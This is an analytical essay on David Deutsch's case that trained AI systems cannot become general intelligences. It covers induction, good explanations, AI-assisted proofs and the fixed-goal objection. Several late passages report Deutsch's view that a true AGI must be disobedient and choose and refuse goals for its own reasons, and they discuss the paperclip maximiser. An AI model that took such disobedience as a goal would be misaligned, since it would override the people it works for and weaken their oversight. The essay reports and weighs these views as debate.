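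Language models tell stories and write explanations. Deutsch can answer that the knowledge in them came from the training data, but this is hard to check. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* reports that he thinks no behavioural test of AGI exists, because an observer can't tell how much of the knowledge in a program's output was already in its input. Naval (2024) heads part of *The Deutsch Files III*, an interview with Deutsch, "Proving Something About AGI is Inherently Impossible".

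Deutsch thinks his critics overrate testing when they object that an untestable claim isn't worth much. His example, as *Book Review* retells it from *The Beginning of Infinity*, is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test this theory, but nobody should bother, because it doesn't explain how grass would cure a cold or why the dose is one kilogram and not two. People can criticise philosophical claims by argument even though they can't test them by experiment. This is a fair defence of discussing universal explainers, but because such claims are untestable, Deutsch can't point to any experiment showing that language models are not universal explainers.

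Some indirect evidence comes from people trying to learn from machines. If people are universal explainers, no AI can have a concept that they are inherently unable to understand. Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to find solutions in physics that physicists can no longer follow, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a summary of an extract from a book by Grace Huckins. He hopes other tools, perhaps neural networks, will break the solutions into pieces that people can understand.

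Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried something similar with AlphaZero, a chess program. She picked out several concepts in its play that were new to people, checked that a weaker network could learn them, and showed grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had used them. The grandmasters then solved more of the related puzzles, and their comments suggested they partly understood the ideas. This is mildly encouraging for Deutsch, though Kim admits chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science.

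### Conjecture, criticism and good explanations

Deutsch's account of knowledge comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Both reject inductivism, the view that people arrive at theories by generalising from repeated experience. In the 2012 essay that forum users debated in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch recalls seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19. These observations all fitted the rule "years begin with 19", but he never believed it because he understood how people number years. He was therefore not surprised when the first digits changed to 20.

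On Popper's account, people start with a problem and guess at a solution, which he called a conjecture. They then look for faults in it by argument and experiment, and replace it with a better guess. Data can help eliminate a conjecture, but someone has to think of it first.

A guess can survive its tests without being a good explanation. In his TED talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch (2009) proposed that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. He contrasted two explanations of winter. In a Greek myth, the goddess Demeter makes the earth cold out of grief whenever her daughter Persephone has to return to the underworld. A different god with a different grief would have explained winter just as well, and a Greek who learned that Australia has summer during the Greek winter could easily have changed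 the myth to fit. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere tips towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. This also explains why the midday sun is higher in summer, and it implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. If both had winter at the same time, no small change to the tilt could save the explanation.

An explanation can be free of unnecessary detail and still be easy to vary, as a commenter pointed out in *David Deutsch*, a forum thread about the talk. The theory that everyone acts out of self-interest is very simple, but people can stretch it to cover any behaviour. Deutsch gives no formula for how hard an explanation is to vary, so developers can't simply make it a training objective.

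Deutsch gives prediction only a minor part in creating explanations. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagined an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could use it to find out whether a spaceship would explode, but they would still have to design the spaceship. The example slightly understates the usefulness of prediction, because with a fast enough oracle, engineers could test millions of designs and keep the best, which is roughly how LeCun's robot arms choose their movements. But there are far too many possible spaceships to test at random, so someone would still have to think of promising designs.

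### Can a program derive theories from data?

Some researchers hold the very view that Deutsch rejects. *Induction and physical theory formation as well as universal computation* (2016) presents machine learning as a general, systematic way to generate formal theories in physics. Several of Deutsch's critics on the forum relied on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of how to predict any sequence from its beginning. It considers every program that could have produced the data x so far and gives shorter programs more weight:

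M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next symbol is b is M(xb) / M(x), where xb is the data x followed by b.

Deutsch's calendar example refutes a crude form of induction, but not this method. Suppose the data is the list of years from 1900 to 1999. One program that fits the data counts upwards. Another prints 19 followed by a two-digit counter that goes back to 00 after 99. If the first program is 50 bits long and the second is 60, the first gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight. If these are the only two programs considered, the method gives a probability of about 99.9 per cent that the next year is 2000 and not 1900.

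Critics complained that the essay doesn't mention Solomonoff. But in a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch makes an objection that applies to Solomonoff's method. He argues that updating probabilities can only choose among guesses or fine-tune them, not produce a new one. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by starting with every guess that a computer can express. However, no computer can carry it out, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce the data.

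A practical version of the method has to ignore nearly all possible programs, and choosing which few to consider is the problem Deutsch calls conjecture. One of the forum's users compared the full method to a Go program that examines every possible sequence of moves. When another user insisted that creativity "is just search", someone replied that this explains as little as saying dark matter is just physics.

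Deutsch also has a more technical argument against induction. Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation* mentions his work on a theorem by Popper and the philosopher David Miller. Let h be a theory and e some evidence. Logically, h is equivalent to two statements taken together, "h or e" and "h or not e". The evidence guarantees the first, so Popper and Miller took the second to be the part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence. When someone learns e, the probability of that part changes by

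P(h or not e | e) − P(h or not e) = −(1 − P(h | e)) · (1 − P(e))

The right-hand side can't be positive. For example, if a theory h implies evidence e, and their initial probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5, learning e doubles the probability of h to 0.4 but lowers the probability of "h or not e" from 0.7 to 0.4. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence never supports what a theory says beyond the evidence.

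The algebra is right, but "h or not e" is a strange way to represent the part of a theory that goes beyond the evidence. A theory of sunrises implies that the sun will rise tomorrow as well as today, and in ordinary probability theory today's sunrise can make tomorrow's more likely. Language models also get better at predicting text they have never seen, so learning from data clearly works in some sense. Deutsch's stronger point is that we may be able to predict something successfully and still lack an explanation of it.

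### Training as variation and selection

In a 2012 essay, Deutsch argued that ordinary programming won't produce AGI. He used the example of ordering a program that explains dark matter. Programmers normally start by specifying which outputs are acceptable, but anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already have them, so the program would create nothing new.

However, a developer can often specify a check without knowing the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check rejects the failures, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This is a crude form of conjecture and criticism. The forum's users similarly argued that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter and compare them with existing observations. But agreement with observations is a weak check, since a bad explanation such as the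 myth of Persephone can pass it.

Biological evolution also works by variation and selection, and Deutsch agrees that it creates knowledge, such as the knowledge in a wolf's genes. He denies that this knowledge is explanatory. A defender of deep learning can reply that evolution also produced human beings, who do create explanations, without a specification or any understanding of how conjecture works.

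In 2012 Deutsch argued that developers could not evolve an AGI by selecting programs with the Turing test, because an automatic judge would itself have to be an AGI. Human evolution needed no such judge. In the later essay, he considers evolving AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual environment. He objects that nobody knows how to do this without causing vast suffering, but he does not argue that it is impossible. Training might therefore produce conjecture even if nobody knows how to program it, which makes the last step of his argument the weakest.

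Deutsch has another reason for denying that there has been progress. People create explanations and apes don't, so he infers that this ability must come from the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This suggests that researchers have missed one compact idea. A forum user gave a counterexample in which intelligence requires A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees have the first three. D may be small, but it is useless without the others, and anyone who builds A, B and C has made a great deal of progress.

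### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts well also learns the explanation. They simulated planets orbiting stars in many solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions.

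Newton explained such orbits with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, this time to give the force on each planet. If it had been using gravity to predict the orbits, it should have learned this easily. They used a formula-searching program to find the equation that best fitted the network's answers. The program found a different equation for each sample of solar systems, and these equations made no physical sense and did not match Newton's law. The network had apparently learned a collection of shortcuts that work for particular orbits.

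Deutsch would expect this. Johannes Kepler described the shapes and speeds of the planets' orbits before Newton explained them, and the network did not get from Kepler's description to Newton's explanation. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Collins recalls that people in the 1980s claimed a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws. But BACON had found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, and nobody had asked it to decide which observations counted as data.

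The orbit experiment does not rule out that prediction can lead to a deeper model. Othello-GPT also trained only on sequences, and it kept track of the board. The results may differ because a network can extrapolate an orbit from the last few positions but can hardly predict legal Othello moves without knowing where the discs are. The experiment also does not show that a large language model can't use explanations. It can state and apply Newton's law because people have written the law down. Deutsch's main concern is whether it can create an explanation that nobody has written down.

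### Is a proof an explanation?

Mathematical results from 2026 are a harder case for Deutsch, because the training data can't have contained the answers. Early in the year, Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem 1196, a 60-year-old question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the model came up with the main idea and leading mathematicians then verified it. 72news.ru reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in mid-November. The conjecture concerns the limits of quantum computing, the field Deutsch founded.

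OpenAI's claims are larger but less settled. In September 2026, the company reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. According to the introduction to Collins's article, many mathematicians criticised the claim. Genewein and colleagues list the result more modestly, as a proof about the forced version of the equations. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October vary in how thoroughly they have been checked. Many come with proofs in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. For the rest, mathematicians have to read the arguments.

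Even a correct proof may explain little. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. For instance, if "A" and "A implies B" are already on the list, "B" may come next. The definition doesn't require the list to show why the theorem is true.

The first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof starts from n = 1, where the formula holds, and shows that adding the next odd number to n² gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². The formula therefore holds for every n, but the algebra leaves it looking like a coincidence. Another proof starts with a single dot and repeatedly adds a layer of dots along two adjacent sides to make a larger square. Each layer takes the next odd number of dots, which shows why the sums are squares.

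A proof is not automatically an explanation in Deutsch's sense, but it may contain one. His criterion that good explanations are hard to vary doesn't neatly separate proofs that explain from proofs that don't, because almost any change to a line of a formal proof will break it, even if the proof explains nothing.

The search for a proof is a better place to look for creativity than the finished text. For Problem 1196, a model proposed an idea that no mathematician had given it, and people then looked for mistakes in it. In Popper's terms, that is a conjecture followed by criticism. Deutsch's argument about dark matter doesn't apply here, because a developer can specify what counts as a proof without knowing the proof. Deutsch can still say that this makes mathematics a special case. Collins also accepts that computers can discover things people could not, if they work in a closed space with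 fixed rules or clean data. Physics has no checker like Lean, and a new theory may change what counts as a good answer.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defends deep learning but makes much the same distinction. In January 2026 he said that AGI would have to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and that solving any number of Erdős problems would not be enough. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the remark with approval. A month later, Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026) reported Hassabis's view that finding the right question is always harder than solving a conjecture, and that AI systems can't do it. Both remarks came before the autumn's results, but those results mostly answered questions that people had already asked.

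Mathematicians disagree about whether answers are what they want. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford responds to colleagues who say that the purpose of mathematics is for people to develop their own understanding. He thinks they should protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working. Deutsch does not seem to have commented publicly on the new proofs.

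### The quantum gravity test

However, Deutsch has accepted a test for AGI. On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. According to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford.

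Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could also describe how it had done so, what problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on that one. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch agreed this would show that the model was AGI.

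Deutsch's answer conflicts less than it seems to with his view that no behavioural test of AGI exists. His usual worry is that the knowledge was already in the input, and nobody could have put a successful theory of quantum gravity there. Windows Central objected that a system might solve this one problem and be poor at everything else. Under Deutsch's theory, this is not a serious worry, because the ability to create explanations is the same whatever the subject, so one clear case would be enough.

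Testing an AI on quantum gravity would be slow. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, rejects the idea that AI will solve quantum gravity next, after the mathematical problems. A proof can show that a theory is consistent, but only experiments can show that it describes nature, and Deutsch told Pinker that experiments take time however fast a machine thinks. Hassabis has proposed a quicker test, which The News' *New AGI benchmark* calls the Einstein test. Developers would train a system on nothing later than 1911 and see whether it produced general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists could judge the answer at once, and the developers would know what had been in the training data.

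Hassabis's test leaves out the part of Altman's that Deutsch cares about most, the account of why the system chose its problem. In his response, quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and does not consist of turning prompts into output. A language model can already write a plausible account of why it chose a problem, even when a user chose it, so to pass the test as Deutsch understands it, the account would also have to be true.

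## The fixed-goal objection: the argument and the replies

*Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch's essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, contains his fullest statement of the objection that no system trained towards a fixed goal can be general. He repeated a view from the essay in Berlin when he said that human thinking is mostly about choosing motivations. The objection applies to more than language models, since LeCun's JEPA is also trained towards a target.

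### From chess to a general argument

Deutsch's main example is the chess engine. The possible sequences of moves from any position form a finite tree, and the engine searches for a branch that leads to checkmate or, failing that, to a draw. The tree is far too large to search completely. Deutsch says that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to branches likely to lead to the program's "immutable goal".

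A standard technique called alpha-beta pruning shows what he means. Suppose an engine has found that move A leads to at least a draw. It then looks at move B and finds that the opponent has a winning reply. It can drop B without checking the opponent's other replies, because none of them could make B better than A. If every position has 35 legal moves, which is roughly average for chess, a complete search three moves ahead for each side evaluates 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. At its best, pruning cuts this to about 86,000 and still finds an equally good move.

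However, pruning is safe only because the result of the game is all that counts. The replies to B that the engine skipped might include the most beautiful continuation. Deutsch's history is slightly oversimplified, since engines also improved by running on faster computers and searching more positions, but all these improvements served one goal.

Deutsch writes that an AGI could learn to win at chess too, but that it could also refuse to play, or decide mid-game to go for the most interesting continuation. It could try to win with an amusing arrangement of pieces, as grandmasters occasionally do, or invent a new game. A chess engine has a fixed goal and fixed constraints, whereas an AGI can look for "a better goal under unknown constraints".

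In his conversation with Pinker, hosted by Walker, Deutsch also argued that an algorithm, in the strict mathematical sense, must finish and deliver what its designer intended, but thinking need not. Someone who sets out to solve a physics problem may come back a year later with the solution, the conclusion that there is none, or something nobody had thought of.

Suppose developers train a model with a reward of 1 when a checker accepts its proof of a conjecture, and 0 otherwise. If the conjecture is false, a model that finds a counterexample gets 0, the same as a model that writes nonsense. The developers can add a reward for counterexamples, but they can't add one for a result they haven't imagined, such as the discovery that a related question is more important.

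Deutsch does not set out his argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. A general intelligence can solve problems whose constraints nobody knows in advance.
2. To do so, it may have to change any of its goals, because goals are ideas, which a thinker creates, criticises and improves along the way.
3. So a system that cannot revise one of its goals is not a general intelligence.
4. Training a system to meet a predetermined, testable objective gives it a goal that it cannot revise.
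5. So this kind of training cannot produce AGI, and developers who want AGI will have to drop it.

Pinker questioned the second step. He accepted that a problem-solver should have no limits on its knowledge, but asked why it should have none on its goals. By a goal he meant only a state that a system works to reach, so even a thermostat has one. Deutsch replied that a thermostat isn't creative. A creative system looking for new ways to generate electricity in 1900, he argued, would have needed values to choose between steam, electrochemistry and the sun. If it could not change those values, it would have reached a dead end once it had explored everything they allowed.

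Deutsch made a version of this argument to Patel about people's lives. If someone makes every short-term goal serve one long-term goal, and the long-term goal is mistaken, they may not find out for 50 years, by which time it is too late to correct it.

The electricity example shows that an inquirer must be able to change direction, for instance from steam to uranium, but not that an inquirer must be able to give up the aim of generating electricity. Andrew Wiles created new mathematics while pursuing one aim, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for about seven years. Deutsch can answer that Wiles was free to stop, but he still needs examples of problems that people could solve only by dropping their original aim. Alchemy may be one, since the study of matter advanced a great deal after chemists stopped trying to turn lead into gold. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman have run experiments to test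 the related idea that a search can sometimes get further without an objective.

### Which goal is fixed?

The fourth step applies the argument to deep learning, and it depends on what "goal" means. The word could refer to the training objective, the learned goal (what the trained system tends to bring about) or the assigned goal (what a user asks for). The third step must be about the learned goal, because that goal determines which ideas a system pursues, but the fourth step starts from the training objective. The argument therefore works only if training a system towards an objective makes it pursue that objective from then on.

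The fixed-goal objection is nearly true of a chess engine. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The finished program tends to win, and a user can't ask it to do anything else. A programmer could reverse the rewards and use the same method to train a program that loses, but AlphaZero can't make that change itself.

For a language model, the three goals come apart. Its training objectives, predicting text and then earning rewards for its answers, are not specifically about chess. Once training ends, normally nothing calculates the loss or the reward while the model is talking to a user. Training has shaped the model's behaviour, but the objective no longer acts on it. Here is what happens to the assigned goal in Deutsch's chess example, leaving aside how well the model plays:

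| Request | What is fixed | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Win this game | The rules and the meaning of winning | The choice of moves, and the goal itself if the user changes it |
| Play the most interesting move | The wording of the request | What counts as interesting |
| Invent a new game | The task of producing a game | The rules, and the goal of the new game |
| Decline to play | The instruction not to play | The reason given, if any |

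The design of an engine like AlphaZero rules out the second and third requests. To choose an interesting move, the language model needs a standard of interest, such as a surprising sacrifice, that neither the developers nor the user has supplied. To invent a game, it has to invent a goal for the players. If it works through a few turns and finds that the first player always wins, it can change the winning condition. It has then created, criticised and revised an objective during the search, as in Deutsch's second step. But that objective still serves a goal set by the user, whereas Deutsch's AGI would think of the new game in the middle of the old one without being asked.

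The last request shows how hard it is to satisfy Deutsch. A model that declines because the user told it to decline is obeying. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, so many refusals that no user asked for are still behavior that training rewarded. Deutsch wants a system to refuse for its own reasons, in pursuit of a goal it chose itself.

The learned goal is hardest to describe. A language model may have learned to do what users ask or to write whatever earned approval in training, or it may have learned a mixture of tendencies with no single aim. Researchers cannot infer which from the training objective alone, so they have to run experiments.

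One version of the objection still applies despite this distinction. A model can change its mind within a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights, with the same tendencies from training. A person who gives up an ambition normally stays changed. This is a good reason to doubt that present language models can revise their goals as people do. But the limitation comes from the lack of continual learning (learning during use), not from having been trained on an objective. The criticism would not apply to a system that kept learning, even if its initial training had a fixed target.

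### Can one objective contain many goals?

A defender of deep learning can also argue that some objectives are too broad to confine thought. Predicting all kinds of text is very different from winning at chess, because people write to pursue almost every goal they have.

Suppose the training data includes a game in which a father deliberately plays badly so that his young daughter can win. A network that models every player as trying to win might give his next move a probability of 0.02, for a penalty of −log 0.02, or about 3.9. A network that infers his goal from the earlier moves might give it a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of about 0.7. Training therefore favours networks that represent the father's goal. Training on text by lawyers, swindlers and saints likewise favours networks that represent the writers' goals. Othello-GPT's internal record of the board shows that networks can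 learn to represent things they never observe directly if this improves their predictions.

Deutsch requires that "the whole space of ideas must be open" to an AGI. In one sense, a language model meets this requirement easily. It calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The exponential function is never zero, so every token has some chance and the network could produce any text, though developers often have the software ignore the least likely tokens. But random typing could also produce any text, so Deutsch must mean that an AGI can take any idea seriously, develop it and act on it.

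His best reply is that representing a goal is different from adopting it. A novelist can work out how a murderer would hide a body without wanting to kill anyone. *Simulators*, an influential 2022 essay by janus, similarly describes language models as simulating characters who have goals. Researchers disagree about this description. violet hour, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several critics, including Habryka, who called the essay's core thesis wrong, and Turner, who thought talk of simulation often gives a false sense of understanding.

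But the distinction also creates a problem for Deutsch. If a language model represents goals without adopting any, it hasn't adopted the goal of predicting text either. It would then have no fixed goal of its own, and the fourth step of his argument would be false. A critic could still make Sutton's separate objection that the model lacks a goal.

Reinforcement learning makes Deutsch's description more plausible. It strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, which may include pursuing some goals that the model had only learned to represent during pretraining. A model rewarded only for winning at chess would probably become something like a chess engine if it were trained for long enough. But developers reward models for many kinds of task, and the user's request determines which one the model does.

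### The example of natural selection

The strongest counterexample to the fourth step is the human mind. Natural selection makes genes more common if they cause more copies of themselves to survive, yet this simple process produced people who can question any of their goals. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a blog post by a writer partly sympathetic to Deutsch, quotes a reader called thomas_mk, who argues that creativity and agency helped our ancestors solve problems. He expects powerful enough reinforcement learning to select for them too, because they are useful for the problems people want AI to solve.

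Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but they did not adopt it as their goal. They use contraception, and some take vows of celibacy. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* summarizes the argument that Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, builds on this fact. He doubts that developers can give an AI the goals they want just by training it, since evolution failed to do this with people. Yudkowsky finds this alarming, but it also counts against Deutsch, because if a system's goals can differ from the criterion that shaped it, a fixed criterion doesn't imply a fixed learned goal.

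Deutsch's followers can answer that natural selection has no objective, because nobody wrote down a test in advance and measured organisms against it. What helps a gene spread depends on the surroundings, which include other evolving organisms. Deutsch told Patel that if researchers simulated the evolution of people from animals, "we don't know what the criteria would be". The simulated creatures would simply walk around an artificial world, and some might become people.

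That does differ from training a model to pass an exam, but only in degree. When AlphaZero plays itself, its opponent also changes constantly, and what wins against one version may lose to the next. Developers specify only the final result, much as natural selection depends only on reproduction.

In the essay, Deutsch also argues that natural selection favoured creativity because people needed it to copy their elders. To imitate a man who cuts a groove in a piece of wood and collects dry kindling, a child must guess that he is trying to light a fire and how each action helps. Deutsch rejects the common assumption that creativity evolved because new ideas helped their inventors. If it had, he argues, rapid progress would have followed as soon as anyone could think creatively. Instead there were hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis, in which hardly anyone lived long enough to benefit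 from an innovation.

Groups that relied on faithful copying also had reason to suppress new ideas. Deutsch thinks these groups trained children so thoroughly with rewards and punishments that adults could no longer imagine living differently. He compares these adults to AI programs and sees prehistory as a warning about what happens to creative minds when rewards and punishments govern everything they do.

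But defenders of deep learning can also use Deutsch's theory. He argues that pressure to imitate complex human behaviour produced the ability to create explanations. Pretraining also pushes a model to imitate complex human behaviour, or at least the part that people have written down. Deutsch says that nobody can imitate new and complex behaviour without understanding what its parts are for, and in 2019 he wrote that no AI could do so. Language models now imitate legal arguments, computer programs and jokes. Either they understand some of what they imitate, or imitation without understanding can go much further than he thought. If the latter is true, it's less clear why our ancestors needed creativity to copy one another.

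He could reply that a child learns from a few demonstrations, while a language model trains on thousands of similar examples. This is Chollet's point about efficiency, and it's a good one. But it would make copying with understanding differ from copying without it in how much data the learner needs, not in whether its training had an objective.

Deutsch's sympathisers are on firmer ground when they say that evolution does not show developers how to repeat its success. Deep Dish points out that AlphaZero could play an enormous number of games against itself, each with a clear winner, and that almost nothing in real life is like this. The post therefore expects reinforcement learning to produce excellent tools for well-defined tasks, and not a general agent. (It calls AlphaZero's reward "very dense", although the program receives only one result per game, at the end. The clear rules and the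 cheapness of the games seem to matter more.)

The post also quotes Ben Chugg, a host of the podcast Increments, on a mathematical result that people often cite for the power of neural networks. For any function of a suitable kind, some network approximates it as closely as one likes. Chugg notes that this network may have to be exponentially large, and that we can't infer anything from its existence about the networks that developers actually train. Similarly, evolution once produced general intelligence, over billions of years, but that doesn't mean a particular training run will. Deutsch concluded that this method can't work, but these replies support only the weaker conclusion that nobody knows whether it will.

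### Tyre's reply: goals need other goals

Another reply addresses the second step, about how people criticise their goals. In 2020 and 2021, Eli Tyre, who ran workshops on reasoning, argued online with critical rationalists, as the followers of Popper and Deutsch call themselves. He set out his case in *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, an unfinished essay that seems to date from January 2021. The essay is about whether AGI would be dangerous, but its account of goals also matters for whether training can produce AGI.

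Tyre agrees with Deutsch that an AGI's goals would be ideas like any others, and that the AGI would change them over time. He also thinks it would be abhorrent to lock present human values into an AGI. But he objects that a mind can only judge a goal by the standards of its other goals.

His example is a student who wonders whether to become a doctor. The student may ask whether medicine will make him happy, how many lives he would save, or whether he only wants to please his parents. Each question appeals to something else he cares about. If someone advised him to spend his life painting things orange because the world would then contain more orange things, the advice would be logically sound, but it would have no effect because he doesn't care how many orange things there are.

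The student can also question the goals he used as standards. He may ask why he wants to save lives or make money, but he needs further goals to answer. This can't go on for ever, so Tyre concludes that it must end either in goals the student holds for no further reason or in a circle of goals that support one another. People start with evolved preferences, such as curiosity, a dislike of pain and a wish to be liked. Tyre thinks these preferences don't determine which goals a person ends up with, but that they do limit where criticism can lead.

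Some sets of goals are also stable under criticism. Tyre says that people with a strong sex drive would refuse a pill that removed it, while asexual people would refuse a pill that gave them one. The evidence for this is thin. On the worksheets he cites from his workshops, participants answered a question about making everyone in the world either asexual or bisexual, not about changing their own desires.

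His extreme case is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AGI whose one basic goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It's creative and good at science, and it regularly thinks of other goals, but it adopts a new goal only if doing so will lead to more paperclips. Its program doesn't forbid it to give up paperclips, but it never finds a reason to.

If Tyre is right, no mind chooses all its goals from nothing, so Deutsch can't require an AGI to do so. He can require only that no goal be permanently protected from criticism. A neural network whose first goals came from training might meet that condition just as well as a person whose first goals came from evolution. And if a paperclip maximiser is possible, the third step is wrong, because a system could be a general intelligence without ever changing its basic goal.

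The claim that such a system is possible follows from the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky describes in *Orthogonality Thesis* as the view that an agent of any level of intelligence can pursue any kind of goal. He argues that if an alien credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. As Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains, the thesis is only that at least one such agent could exist, not that every design or training method could produce one.

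Deutsch rejects the orthogonality thesis. Pinker put to him a version that goes back to the philosopher David Hume, that if values are separate from intelligence, a powerful computer might happily serve people forever. Deutsch answered that he would not call such a computer general, because a creative system can't be obedient. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post about a paper, supports part of his answer by arguing that the thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, and that general intelligence is something more.

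This risks turning the third step into a definition. If "general" just means able to revise every goal, then a paperclip maximiser is not general, whatever else it can do. But that leaves open whether it would fail at anything other than choosing its goals. If it could do all of science, most people would call it an AGI and would be right to worry about it.

Deutsch argues that forcing creativity into a single channel makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and gives the long stasis of prehistory as an example. *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a critical response to one of his talks, describes him as treating values like tools, so that incorrect values weaken whoever holds them. The example from prehistory doesn't really establish that a fixed goal would have this effect. On Deutsch's account, those societies suppressed new ideas of every kind, including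 better tools. A paperclip maximiser would have every reason to welcome new ideas about physics, engineering and politics, and would be closed to criticism only of its goal.

### How critical rationalists can answer Tyre

No critical rationalist seems to have answered Tyre point by point, but the literature contains three possible replies. One is that people can overcome their starting goals. Tyre reports that one of his opponents liked to cite people who are born with a fear of heights but learn to enjoy skydiving. Deep Dish similarly expects an AGI to get around any built-in instinct that conflicts with its best moral explanations. Tyre can accept the skydiving example, since a love of excitement is also a goal and may have been stronger than the fear.

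Another reply is that morality is a kind of knowledge. In the comments on *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a defender of Deutsch says that moral statements belong to the theory of knowledge and don't depend on anything peculiar to human beings. On this view, people gradually change their preferences to fit what they learn about morality, and someone can show that a goal is wrong just as they can show that a belief is false. But the commenter doesn't explain why a mind with very different starting goals would care that its goal was wrong.

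The best reply is that facts can undermine a goal. Deep Dish retells Deutsch's example of the doctrine that Providence intended black people to be slaves. A bestselling book by a slave would not have logically disproved the doctrine, but it would have undermined people's explanations for it and might have led them to rethink what a good society was. Deutsch's general point is that people cannot deduce moral rules from facts but can use facts to criticise moral explanations.

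Tyre's principle is too strong, because someone whose only aim is to serve Zeus can lose that aim on learning that Zeus doesn't exist, without weighing it against any other goal. But the example doesn't show that a paperclip maximiser could lose its goal, because paperclips exist and wanting more of them doesn't depend on a false belief.

Lance Bush, a psychologist quoted in the same post, asks why a process of criticism should lead everyone to the same moral values when it would not lead them to the same favourite colour. The post does not argue the point and expresses uncertainty about it. Deutsch's second step therefore depends partly on whether there are moral truths that any good enough thinker would come to accept. Philosophers have disputed this for centuries, and experiments on neural networks are unlikely to settle it.

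### Why nobody can set a test for disobedience

According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Deutsch said in a talk at Cambridge that AI, considered as a computer program, is "the opposite of AGI". In the essay, he explains that introductions to computing used to describe a computer as a TOM, or Totally Obedient Moron, and that he thinks the description still fits every program. He wants a DATA, or Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application.

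Developers can't train for disobedience in the usual way, because they can't test for it. Deutsch imagines a school where disobedience is a compulsory subject with an exam at the end of term. A pupil who does what the exam requires is being obedient. In the same way, a model rewarded for ignoring instructions would be following a more complicated instruction.

Deutsch agrees with Turing's guess that people will recognise an AGI when they see one, but says that this won't help anyone build it. So people might notice disobedience that nobody had tested for. They would still have to find out whether the system disobeyed because it was thinking for itself or because it had a fault, as when a printer fails to print.

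He also suggests a more technical criterion for an AGI, which is that nobody can prove from its initial state what it will never think, except by running it. This doesn't separate AGIs from other programs, because the same limit applies to many programs that nobody would call intelligent. No general method can determine whether a program will ever produce a given output, which is also why Solomonoff induction is impossible to carry out.

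The fixed-goal objection is very hard to refute by experiment, because whatever a model does in a test, a critic can attribute its behavior to its training or instructions. The critic could say much the same about people, whose rebellions also have causes in their genes and upbringing.

### Would reward training wrong an AGI?

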